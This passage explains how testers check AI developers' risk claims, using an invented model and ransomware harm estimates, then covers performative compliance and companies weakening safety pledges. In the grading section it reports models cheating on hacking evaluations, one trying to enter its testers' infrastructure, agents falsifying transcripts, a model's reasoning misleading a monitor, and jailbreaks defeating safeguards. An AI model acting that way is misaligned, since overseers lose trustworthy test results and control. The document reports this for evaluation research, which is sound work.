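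The rule of three also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose a tester runs one scenario 3,000 times and the safeguards always hold. That is good evidence about that scenario. It is hardly any evidence about the next one, because whatever made L-5 refuse this particular request (a telltale word, perhaps) was present all 3,000 times. Running 30 scenarios 100 times each is better, but still falls well short of 3,000 independent trials. Statisticians often use this approximation:

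effective number of runs = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *N* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number of runs per scenario, and *ρ* measures how alike the runs of one scenario are, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different scenarios) to 1 (identical). With 30 scenarios, 100 runs of each and *ρ* at 0.5, the 3,000 runs provide about as much information as 59 independent runs. If none failed, the tester could put the failure rate below roughly 5%, but only for scenarios drawn from the same pool. The tester should nearly always spend its money on new scenarios before more repeats. Runs can also stop being independent in ways nobody planned, as happened when OpenAI's agents began passing discoveries to one another.

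### Grading, and reporting what went wrong

A program can check whether a team reached the important systems on a practice network, but it may not detect how the team got there. AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, and The Decoder reported that one model tried to get into AISI's own testing infrastructure after a mistake had made its task unsolvable. A model that looks up the answer gets credit for a skill it may not have. But if the tester marks the run as a failure, they may miss a skill the model does have, and the ability to cheat may itself be dangerous. The tester should count such runs separately and give the result both with and without them.

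The tester finds them by reading the logs, which can also be unreliable. METR found that agents in the OpenAI incident had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The system under test should not be able to change its own records, so the tester keeps a second log on a machine outside the practice network. Graders should also judge a model's actions before they read its reasoning. One of Anthropic's automated monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning persuaded it that nothing real was at stake. In the L-5 trial, two people grade each run without knowing which group the team was in, and a third settles disagreements. The tester also notes any sign that L-5 recognised the test, because this may have changed its behaviour.

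Something goes wrong in every large test, so a report that mentions no faults is probably incomplete. Readers need to know how many runs the tester discarded and why, which tasks were broken, and whether anything leaked out of the environment. Broken tasks alone can distort a score. If all 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved were impossible, no model could score above 78% on that test without cheating, and a model that scored 60% would have solved 77% of the solvable tasks.

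In the invented case, the practice network crashed during three runs, and the tester repeated them with new teams, as its plan required. These are the final results:

| Invented results | Expected beforehand | Measured | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that got in, without L-5 | 10% | 6 of 60 (10%) | 5–20% |
| Teams that got in, with L-5's full help | 20% | 15 of 60 (25%) | 16–37% |
| Teams that went on to reach the important systems, without L-5 | 25% | 15 of 60 (25%) | 16–37% |
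| Teams that went on to reach the important systems, with L-5's full help | 50% | 30 of 60 (50%) | 38–62% |
| Attacks in which the safeguards failed | 10% | 15 of 100 (15%) | 9–23% |

The specialists did not find a universal jailbreak in their week. The two measured rates that differ from the expected ones both differ in the dangerous direction, although every expected figure lies within its measured range, so no single result proves any of these assumptions wrong. The teams also recorded that an attempt took an average of 36 hours without L-5 and 27 with its full help. A gang working the same hours could therefore make a third more attempts, whereas Larkfield had assumed that the number of attacks would stay the same.

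## Estimating harm from the results and comparing it with the declaration

In the test, a quarter of the teams with L-5's full help got into the practice network, compared with a tenth of the teams without it. Larkfield's claim is about dollars lost in a year, so the tester cannot contradict it with these percentages alone. With the same test results, L-5 would add roughly $120,000 to the damage if criminals attacked ten mid-sized firms a year, and more than a billion dollars if they attacked 100,000.

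A test score is therefore one input to an estimate of harm, but developers seldom make that estimate. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) noted in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* that in its report on the o1 model, OpenAI gave many separate measurements of biological ability but did not explain what they meant for real-world risk.

### Multiplying the steps

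The simplest method is to multiply the numbers along the route from hazard to harm. For L-5 the calculation is:

added attacks = attempts × share of attempts in which the safeguards fail × (success rate with full help − success rate without help)

The formula subtracts the unassisted rate because some of these attacks would have succeeded without help. To find the success rate with full help, the tester multiplies the chance of getting in (25%), the chance of then reaching the important systems (50%) and the chance that backups fail (40%), which gives 5%. The tester measured the first two chances and took the third from insurance records.

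| Invented figures, per year | Larkfield's assumptions | Tester's results |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,000 | 2,000 (not measured) |
| Share in which the safeguards fail | 10% | 15% |
| Success rate with full help | 4% | 5% |
| Success rate without help | 1% | 1% |
| Added successful attacks | 6 | 12 |
| Added damage, at $2 million each | $12 million | $24 million |

The tester's figure is twice what Larkfield's assumptions imply, and $4 million over the declared limit of $20 million. With only one of Larkfield's errors, the figure would have stayed under the limit, at $18 million for the higher failure rate or $16 million for the higher success rate. Small errors in the same direction multiply, so a tester who checked each assumption separately and found it roughly right could still fail to notice that the conclusion was false.

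The tester also found that an attempt took 27 hours with L-5's full help instead of 36. Criminals would save those nine hours only when the safeguards failed, so their average attempt would take about 34.7 hours. If they spent the saved time on further attacks, they could make about 4% more attempts, which would raise the added damage to about $26.5 million. The tester reports this figure separately because nobody knows whether they would.

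### Steps that depend on each other

As in the event tree, each percentage must apply only to attacks that have reached that step. The chance that steps *A* and *B* both succeed is P(A) × P(B given A), and using P(B) instead can give a badly wrong answer.

In a hypothetical example, half of all gangs are skilled. A skilled gang has an 80% chance of getting in and, once in, an 80% chance of reaching the important systems. An unskilled gang has a 20% chance at each step. So 64% of skilled gangs and 4% of unskilled gangs complete both steps, an average of 34%. Multiplying the average chances across all gangs, 50% at each step, gives only 25%. This is too low because most of the gangs that get in are skilled, so their average chance at the second step is 68%.

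A Bayesian network keeps track of such connections. The analyst draws a node for each event or condition, adds arrows from causes to effects, and gives each node its probabilities for every combination of its causes. Here "skill" would have an arrow to each of the two steps. The network also lets the analyst update the probabilities as evidence comes in. For instance, learning that a gang got in raises the chance that it is skilled from 50% to 80%.

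The footholds in the L-5 trial let weaker teams into the second stage, so the 50% figure for that stage may be too low. The tester's $24 million estimate, which depends on that figure, may therefore be too low as well.

A jailbreak that criminals share is another common cause. Most years might pass without anyone finding one, but in a bad year every gang might copy the same one. Testing attackers separately would not reveal this pattern. Touzet and colleagues also warn that phishing attackers learn from their first hundred failures, so an analyst who treats the next attempt as just like the others will underestimate the chance of an eventual break-in.

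A complete network would need far more numbers than anybody could supply. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, need fewer because they ask for the probability of each step given only the previous step and the AI system's ability. They acknowledge that this leaves out some real connections. For example, an easier crime would probably attract more criminals, but their method does not link the success rate to the number of attackers.

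### Asking experts for the missing numbers

No trial of L-5 can show how many attacks criminals will attempt, and police see only some of them. Risk analysts estimate such numbers through expert elicitation, which means collecting experts' judgements by a set procedure. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is one such procedure.

Each expert first studies the question alone and gives four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. The experts then compare their answers and reasons. They don't have to agree, because the discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence. Each expert then gives a second estimate privately, and the analysts combine these second estimates mathematically.

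In early 2025, Murray and a team at SaferAI used the protocol to link benchmark results to the chance of success at one step in a crime. They described a criminal gang that, without AI, had a 25% chance of creating and installing working malware at a large company. They showed experts five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. The fastest human team had taken seven minutes to solve the easiest and five and a half hours to solve the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the gang's chance of success if that task was the hardest its AI system could reliably solve.

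The estimates were 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Models have improved so much since then that the higher range is probably the relevant one now.

Only seven experts answered every question in the exercise, and the researchers excluded two people's answers because they had misunderstood the exercise. The experts had only about 15 minutes per puzzle, and some felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles got steadily harder. Discussion helped in places. For example, one expert's estimate for the easiest puzzle fell from 75% to 30% after the group talked.

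The experts worked in two groups and reached different conclusions. One group thought that a model that solved hard puzzles would help gangs a lot, because many of them lack technical skill. The other thought it would help only a little, because real malware work is messier than puzzles. A controlled trial like the one for L-5 could have settled this disagreement, which more puzzle results could not, so Murray and colleagues recommend such trials.

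There is some evidence that expert review catches gross errors. For their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a risk model, wrote plausible reasons for the false values, and sent the model to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. That was one reviewer in a field with plenty of data, so the result is only mildly reassuring about a field with less data, such as biological weapons.

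For L-5, the invented tester asks a panel of police analysts and insurers how many attacks to expect on mid-sized firms. They give 500 as the lowest plausible number, 2,000 as the most likely and 5,000 as the highest. Analysts often turn three such numbers into a smooth curve called a PERT distribution, whose mean is:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Here the mean is 2,250. It is above the most likely value because the panel thought the number could be much higher than 2,000 but not much lower.

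### From single figures to a range

Each measured number for L-5 has its own margin of error. Combining the most alarming values gives $81 million of added damage, while combining the most reassuring ones gives a slight reduction in ransomware losses. Both extremes are very unlikely, because every measurement would have to be wrong in the same direction at once.

A Monte Carlo simulation gives a more sensible range. A computer draws a random value for each input, with more likely values drawn more often, and calculates the damage. It repeats this many thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the range.

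With the number of attempts fixed at 2,000, the range for L-5 is roughly $10 million to $50 million, and about 60% of the simulated results are over the $20 million limit. Using the panel's curve for the number of attempts widens the range to roughly $7 million to $65 million. Both ranges include $20 million, so the result is inconclusive under the tester's plan.

Most of the width of the range comes from the trial with people, because it had only 60 teams in each group. The 100 attempts on the safeguards contribute about half as much. Larkfield would therefore get a clearer answer by paying for more teams than by paying for more attempts. It could also improve the safeguards. If they failed in 5% of attempts instead of 15%, the central estimate would fall to $8 million.

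### A published model of ransomware

The most detailed public attempt to do this for real AI systems dates from December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack. In one of them, gangs of about ten people break into small and medium-sized firms, steal their data, lock their files and demand a ransom. Without AI, the calculation is:

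10 gangs × 200 attempts each × 6.4% success × $0.8 million per success ≈ $102 million a year

Each of these numbers depends on several others. For attempts, for example, the researchers estimated that a ten-person gang has enough staff for about 150 a year. They also estimated 350 from reports of how many attacks individual criminals had carried out, and 400 from the number of payouts a gang needs to stay motivated. They settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500. For the number of gangs, they assumed that the main ransomware groups have about 700 partners and narrowed these down by size, targets and methods to an estimate of ten gangs, with a range from one to 40.

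They then asked how each number would change if the gangs could use the best AI systems of late 2025. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. Since the experts could not work through all nine models, the researchers also had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. The simulated experts' answers gave a most likely total of $103 million a year, with a 90% range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion.

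The $1 million difference between the two figures does not measure the damage AI added, because the $102 million is a product of best guesses, whereas the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided curve whose average is much higher. The human experts expected AI to increase the damage far more than the simulated experts did, in places by more than ten times as much. The two groups mostly agreed on the chance of success at each step but disagreed on quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack.

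In seven of the nine models, AI increased the expected damage. In the other two it appeared to reduce the damage, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the ones they started from. This apparent reduction is probably due more to how the simulated experts made their estimates than to any effect of AI on crime.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Their model assumes that attackers have the AI system's full help, so it would overstate the danger of a system with good safeguards. They suggest multiplying the estimate by the chance that attackers get that help, as the L-5 formula does. The ranges may also understate the danger, because they describe uncertainty about an *average* year and may miss a rare and enormous attack. The project's main achievement is to show its workings, so that a reader who thinks 200 attempts is too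 many can change the number and see how the estimate changes.

### Contradicted, not contradicted or undecidable

To compare the estimate with the declaration, the tester needs rules that it fixed before the results came in. For an input that nobody can measure, it should use the value the developer declared, unless outside evidence clearly points to another. The verdict then depends on where the 95% range lies:

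- **Contradicted:** the whole range is above the declared limit.
- **Not contradicted:** the whole range is below it.
- **Undecidable:** the range includes the limit.

The report should also state how far each unmeasured input would have to move to change the verdict.

If the tester contradicts a claim, the developer should withdraw or correct it, or improve the safeguards and have the system tested again. The system may still be acceptable. If Larkfield had declared a limit of $60 million, the same L-5 would have passed, and a regulator might have accepted that limit. But people who relied on the lower figure, such as insurers, need to know that it was wrong.

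A verdict of "not contradicted" does not confirm the declaration. The verdict should carry a date and apply only to the version of the system and the safeguards that the tester examined.

When the result is undecidable, the tester should name the inputs responsible and say what evidence would resolve it. Until that evidence is available, anyone planning for the harm should use the upper end of the range. For L-5 before release, that means preparing for about $50 million of added damage.

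The burden of proof should depend on what somebody wants to conclude. A tester who says publicly that a company's declaration is false should have to show it, which is why the whole range must be above the limit. A developer who wants to release a dangerous system should have to show that the danger is small enough, because it knows the system best and profits from the release. An undecidable result doesn't show that Larkfield's claim was false, and Larkfield can't use it as evidence that L-5 is safe.

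The proof required for release should increase with the possible harm. Almost every result about rare disasters will be undecidable, so a developer could object that a strict rule would be impossible to meet and would block useful systems along with dangerous ones. An undecidable result about ransomware might justify a release to a limited number of customers while the tester collects more data, but one about a pandemic should normally delay the release.

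Experts from government, industry, universities and civil society discussed a similar approach at a meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), an account of the meeting, describes sorting AI systems into tiers by the harm they are expected to cause, with the response to each tier fixed in advance. For example, a 1% chance of a serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. The paper leaves the limits to governments and public debate.

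Caputo and colleagues recommend a safety buffer below each limit, so that a measurement error does not put a dangerous system in too low a tier. The buffer should be larger when the measurements are poorer, and developers should need stronger evidence to shrink it as the danger rises. With a hypothetical buffer of 25%, L-5's estimated damage would have to be below $15 million to count as under the $20 million limit. Larkfield's estimate of $12 million would pass, but the tester's estimate of $24 million would not. A buffer makes decisions more cautious but doesn't resolve the uncertainty, so a regulator should judge separately whether the declaration was true.

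### Checking the estimate after release

Larkfield releases L-5, and two months later a way round its safeguards spreads on a criminal forum. The tester repeats 40 of its attacks through ordinary accounts. The safeguards now fail in 14 of them, which is 35%, with a 95% range of about 22% to 50%. To give Larkfield the benefit of the doubt, the tester uses the company's own assumptions for everything else:

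2,000 × 0.35 × 0.03 = 21 added attacks, or $42 million a year

Across the range for the failure rate, the estimated harm is about $27 million to $61 million. If the safeguards stay this weak for a year, this estimate contradicts the claim on Larkfield's own assumptions. If Larkfield blocks the new method within a week, the year's total will hardly change.

Larkfield now replies that its figure of 2,000 attempts was too high and that 500 is more realistic. The panel had thought 500 just about plausible. With 500 attempts, the central estimate is $10.5 million and the whole range is below the limit, so the results don't contradict the claim. No test of L-5 can show how many attempts criminals make each year, but under the tester's rules, more than about 1,500 would contradict the claim, fewer than about 650 would not, and a number in between would leave the question undecided.

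Larkfield should have to support the new figure, since it is replacing its own number after seeing the result. Insurance and police records can help, because people notice successful attacks far more often than failed ones. At a 1% success rate, 2,000 attempts would have led to about 20 successful attacks in the year before L-5, and 500 attempts to about five. If insurers counted 18, Larkfield could defend its estimate of 500 attempts only by arguing that about 3.6% succeed. That would mean the practice network was much harder to attack than a real firm, so the tester would have to measure L-5's effect again.

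Incidents after release can also provide evidence against the tester's estimate. Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and consistent records show no rise, that is strong evidence against the model. Smaller errors are harder to detect. In a country that expects 20 successful attacks a year, chance alone could easily produce anything from 12 to 29. The estimate after release implies 41, which would stand out. But Larkfield's original assumptions implied 26 attacks and the tester's first estimate implied 32. Several years of records might not show which was closer, and L-5 would be obsolete by then.

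The number of attacks is a better check than the money lost, because costs vary a lot for other reasons. In a survey by the security company Sophos that Murray and colleagues cite, the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack fell from $2.83 million in 2024 to $1.53 million in 2025. With a fall that large, total losses could drop even if the number of attacks rose sharply. Investigators also need to allow for police operations, better backups and rival AI systems. They can't compare the country with one that L-5 has not affected, since criminals anywhere can open an account. They might partly make up for this by checking Larkfield's logs to see whether gangs that the police have identified were using L-5.

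Caputo and colleagues recommend reassessing a released system whenever the threat changes, such as when a capable new criminal group appears or someone discovers a new jailbreaking technique. They think governments are better placed than AI companies to supply information about criminals. They also consider cybersecurity unusually suitable for numerical estimates, because incident reporting systems already exist and AI will probably cause small harms there before large ones.

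### The nuclear industry's two kinds of analysis

Nuclear engineers have long dealt with accidents too rare to count, and they use two kinds of analysis. In a deterministic analysis, they start from a fixed list of severe accidents, such as a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. They add pessimistic assumptions, such as a safety system failing at the same time, and calculate whether the plant stays within set limits. For a cooling-pipe break, US rules require the metal around the fuel to stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Whether the design passes does not depend on how likely the accident is.

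The other kind is probabilistic risk assessment, which also shows engineers which accidents contribute most to the danger. In 1975 a large US study found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more than the large pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on. Four years later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

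Touzet and colleagues found that all five of the industries they studied combine the two approaches, and they want AI regulators to do the same. A deterministic test of an AI system might assume that a skilled attacker already has a working jailbreak and that one layer of safeguards is not working. The system would pass only if the remaining layers stopped the attacker before any damage occurred. For L-5, that might mean suspending the account within a few hours. This test doesn't require an estimate of how many attacks criminals attempt each year, which is the weakest number in the L-5 calculation.

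Nobody can calculate what an AI system will do the way a nuclear engineer can calculate how hot reactor fuel will get. A pass would therefore show only that the safeguards held in the cases the tester tried, not how much harm other routes might cause.

A full probabilistic analysis of L-5 would cover those routes, including other companies' products built on L-5 and requests that look like ordinary office work. It would produce a curve showing the chance that the added damage in a year exceeds $20 million, $100 million or $1 billion. The curve would be far more useful to an insurer than a pass or fail, but the analysis would need many more numbers, most of them from experts.

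Testing alone can prove little about very rare events, as aviation shows. According to Murray and colleagues, US rules require that failures that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight safely happen less than once per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this purely by flying would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the known failure rates of parts, and add backups to reduce it. An AI model has no parts with known failure rates, so a claim that it has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster is at present little more than a guess. For the gravest harms, it is therefore better to test fixed worst cases as pass or fail, even though a pass proves less than it would for a reactor. For frequent and measurable harms like ransomware, a regulator can learn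 more from probabilities.

### The charge of false precision

Critics can object that the arithmetic in such estimates makes guesses look like measurements. L-5's estimate of $24 million was based on 60 teams in each group, 100 attempts to get past the safeguards and an assumption about how many attacks criminals make. Once the number appears in a report, people may forget where it came from. Touzet and colleagues, who favour numerical estimates, warn that people give figures too much weight, especially when they look exact.

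Publishing the range, and never the central figure alone, would help because readers are much less likely to mistake "between $10 million and $50 million" for a measurement. But the range can be too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty that the analyst put into the calculation, and experts are often overconfident. In the ransomware study, some experts whose guesses were far from the group's average still gave narrow ranges.

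When data are scarcer, an assessor can use the broad bands that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend. The UK government's National Risk Register similarly places threats such as pandemics and cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact. Bands work well when the declaration and the evidence are far apart. If a developer declared at most $1 million of damage and the evidence suggested between $10 million and $100 million, the assessor wouldn't need a more exact figure to see that the declaration was too low.

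Sensitivity analysis is the most useful reply, because it shows whether the imprecision matters. The tester changes one input at a time and watches what happens to the result. For the estimate made after L-5's release, with a central figure of $42 million, the results are:

| Invented input | Plausible values | Added damage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts in which the safeguards fail | 22% to 50% | $27 million to $61 million |
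| Rise in the success rate with full help | 1.6 to 7 percentage points | $22 million to $98 million |
| Average loss per successful attack | $1 million to $3 million | $21 million to $63 million |
| Attempts per year | 500 to 5,000 | $10.5 million to $105 million |

The number of attempts is the only input that can bring the estimated damage below $20 million by itself, so the dispute between Larkfield and the tester is mainly about that number. But if the failure rate and the rise in the success rate were both at their lowest, the estimate would also fall, to about $14 million. A careful tester would therefore also run the full simulation.

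Estimating harm involves guesswork with or without numbers. A developer that calls a risk "low" has also made assumptions about criminals, but readers can't see them or work out which one is wrong. The two groups of experts who disagreed about hacking puzzles were able to find the exact source of their disagreement because they had to write down percentages.

The objection is much stronger for harms that have never happened. Nobody has insurance records for pandemics that AI helped to cause or for losing control of an AI system, and a realistic range for the expected deaths might run from almost none to millions. Caputo and colleagues accept that such a range is too wide to be useful. For these risks they would define the tiers by scenarios, with the complete disaster as the highest tier and partial versions below. A tester could then report how many steps of the disaster the system can already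 carry out, without estimating the deaths.

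## Recognising compliance that is only for show

Larkfield and its tester disagree about L-5, but both may be acting in good faith. A developer can also complete every step of a test without caring what it shows. Performative compliance means meeting the visible requirements of a test or rule without reducing or truthfully reporting the risk the rule is meant to control.

Compliance that is only for show falls between honest error and fraud. Larkfield had assumed that L-5's safeguards fail in 10% of attempts, and the tester measured 15%. Larkfield's figure would be an honest error if the company had run 50 fair attacks, seen five failures and believed the result. It would be fraud if its engineers had measured 15% and written down 10%. It would be compliance for show if they had tried only jailbreaks that had been circulating for months, knowing that their filters already blocked most of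 them, and had reported the result accurately. Nobody at Larkfield would then have learned how often a real criminal gets through.

Compliance for show differs from a mistake in what people at the company knew, which outsiders rarely see. But outsiders can see how the company reacts when a gap is discovered. For example, Anthropic itself reported that its filters had not covered contractor traffic, which fits a mistake better than compliance for show.

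### Seven forms and their signs

| Form | Sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claims too vague to fail | Nobody can name a result that would contradict them | The developer has no data to support a number |
| A friendly tester | The tester has never published a finding that the developer disliked | The systems it tested really were safe |
| Too little time or access | The tester asked for weeks and got days, or the report omits what the developer refused | A security concern, or a late change of schedule |
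| A tested version that is not the released one | The last big change came after the test, or ordinary accounts give different results | The late change was a safety improvement |
| Training towards known tests | The system does much better on published scenarios than on new ones | The new scenarios are harder |
| Findings published but not acted on | The next version has the same weakness | A proper fix takes longer than one release |
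| Thresholds moved once a system reaches them | The rule changes around the time a model reaches it, and nobody reports the result under the old rule | The old threshold was badly drawn |

One sign alone is weak evidence that compliance is only for show, because it may have an innocent explanation. Suppose, using invented figures, that one developer in ten is putting on a show, and that a particular sign appears with 60% of those developers and 20% of the sincere ones. Seeing the sign raises the chance of a show from 10% to 25%, and a second, independent sign raises it to 50%. But signs often appear together for an innocent reason. A rushed release, for example, could lead to a short test, a late change to the model and a vague report. The tester should therefore publish the signs it found, with the developer's explanation of each, and not speculate about motives.

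A report can also mislead by giving results only with safeguards on or only with them off. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* argues that developers should test a model both before and after adding safeguards, which they rarely do. In the invented case, the figure with safeguards on (15% of attacks get help) doesn't show how bad things would become if a jailbreak spread, and the figure with safeguards off (a success rate of 5% instead of 1%) makes the released product look worse than it is.

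Other reports describe something slightly different from the product, such as the model inside it. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that researchers examined 30 leading AI agents and found formal safety documents about the agent itself for only four. An agent's tools and permissions affect how much damage it can do, so testing only the model may miss a good part of the risk.

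### Volkswagen's diesel cars

From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. During a test, the software kept emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, within the legal limit. On the road, it turned down the emission controls, and the cars could emit up to 40 times the limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

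In spring 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The nonprofit that commissioned the work, the International Council on Clean Transportation, had expected the American models to do well. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both passed the standard test in a Californian government laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so road driving alone did not explain the high emissions. After the results came out in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults for over a year. It admitted cheating in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next models, and pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

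This was fraud, but a regulator who looked only at test results would have seen perfect compliance. The researchers measured the same thing inside and outside the test and compared the two. They didn't need access to the software or a theory of how the cars were cheating. The L-5 tester does something similar when it repeats its attacks through ordinary accounts after release.

The comparison is harder to make for AI. Anyone could buy a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust, but only Larkfield can supply L-5 without safeguards, and only Larkfield has the records of how people really use it. The road tests also came about five years after the first cars went on sale. Few AI models stay in use that long, so a check that slow would come too late to be useful.

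### New York's audits of hiring software

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing a law on software that helps employers choose job candidates. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias and must publish a summary. For each race and sex category, the auditor calculates:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

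If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply by publishing a very low one.

Few employers published anything. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the documents of 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give candidates.

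The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. The law covers only tools that largely take over the decision from a person, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An outsider can't tell an employer that ignores the law from one that the law doesn't cover, which is what the study's title refers to.

The audits that did appear could also differ widely. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect, or whether to examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. The law also left out disability. Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology told a workshop that when advocates asked why, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management*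 (2025) records her account and a remark by Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research that evaluators usually measure what is easy rather than what matters most.

A rule for AI developers could avoid the worst of New York's problem by requiring every developer above a certain size to file either a test result or a signed statement of why the rule does not apply to it. A regulator can check and punish a false statement much more easily than a missing one.

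### What developers do with outside findings

Developers still do most of the testing of frontier systems themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that developers had carried out 68% of them. Some of the outside evaluators also received money from developers whose systems they helped evaluate.

When outsiders find something alarming, it is often unclear whether anything happens as a result. Stephen Casper and three colleagues investigated this in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Belfer Center published in November 2026. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings. Of these, 211 were bad results about an identifiable model or developer, on matters that developers' own safety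 frameworks treat as possible hazards.

Of the 211 findings, 179 involved a risk that was significant by criteria fixed in advance. For these, Casper and colleagues searched for a public response from the company that was specific, proportionate to the risk and explicitly linked to the finding. A change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access would count. They found none for 154 of the 179, or 86%. They found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case of binding action.

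The 86% includes findings that companies may have addressed without saying so, so it is not the share they ignored. A company may fix a weakness quietly to avoid advertising it or giving a critic the credit, and one broad improvement to its filters might deal with a dozen findings without the company naming any of them. The study does show that the public usually can't tell a quiet fix from no fix at all, and a company that did nothing can benefit from that uncertainty.

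A tester can remove much of the doubt about whether a weakness has been fixed by running the original test again on the next version. Other industries also require whoever receives a finding to respond. When the US National Transportation Safety Board makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation after an accident, the Secretary has 90 days to answer and must give reasons for any refusal. AI developers could answer serious findings on similar terms, withholding details of a weakness until the fix is ready. This would create a record of which developers had decided not to act, though it would not force them to.

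### Commitments that gave way

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems came close to a danger threshold. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the seven reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason to discount their grades, but anyone can check the finding about the pledges by comparing the old and new versions.

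Anthropic's change drew the most attention because its earlier policy had been the firmest. Under that policy, Anthropic set out the safeguards a model would need at each level of ability and committed to pause if it couldn't provide them. It dropped the commitment to pause in version 3.0, released in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that the company couldn't make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter concluded that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind then had a robust commitment not to release AI that they judged highly dangerous.

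Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that a less obvious reason for the change was that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had given in to that pressure. But if a strict threshold tempts a company to fudge its measurements, a looser threshold with honest measurements might be safer. The argument would be more convincing if someone else made the measurements, because the company could then have kept the strict threshold.

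Karnofsky's account appears in Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog. Gallagher also describes how Anthropic handled California's law on frontier AI, which since January 2026 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic wrote a second, thinner document to submit in place of its detailed policy. This document defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. An auditor who checked Anthropic against it would probably pass the company but learn very little from the check.

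OpenAI also has two documents, and the watchdog The Midas Project says it has not fully followed either. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "High" for hacking ability. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring extra safeguards against misalignment at that level, and said OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that this reading was wrong, although the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). It said it had meant the safeguards only for models that can also act on their own over long periods, an ability it admits it has no robust way to measure. If OpenAI's reading is right, nobody could reliably show that the requirement had taken effect.

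The second dispute is about a framework that OpenAI published in May to satisfy the California law. OpenAI promised in it to give every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of the three major releases that followed, including GPT-6 Astra, came with tiers. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" that it had complied, and that its older framework remained the foundation of its safety work. The Midas Project replies that the older framework has no assessment of loss of control. Astra's system card does report how often the model misbehaved in simulated coding tasks, so OpenAI had not ignored the subject. But the company had tied particular safeguards to each tier, so without a tier outsiders can't tell which safeguards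 it has promised to apply.

Google's case concerns whether the company tested the version it released. On 12 February 2026, it updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, and the mode's score on a test of abstract reasoning rose to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for a new assessment after a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so that model's assessment applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests before launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that the public had been using a new model for seven days under its predecessor's assessment. This is plausible, but Gallagher cites no confirmation from Google.

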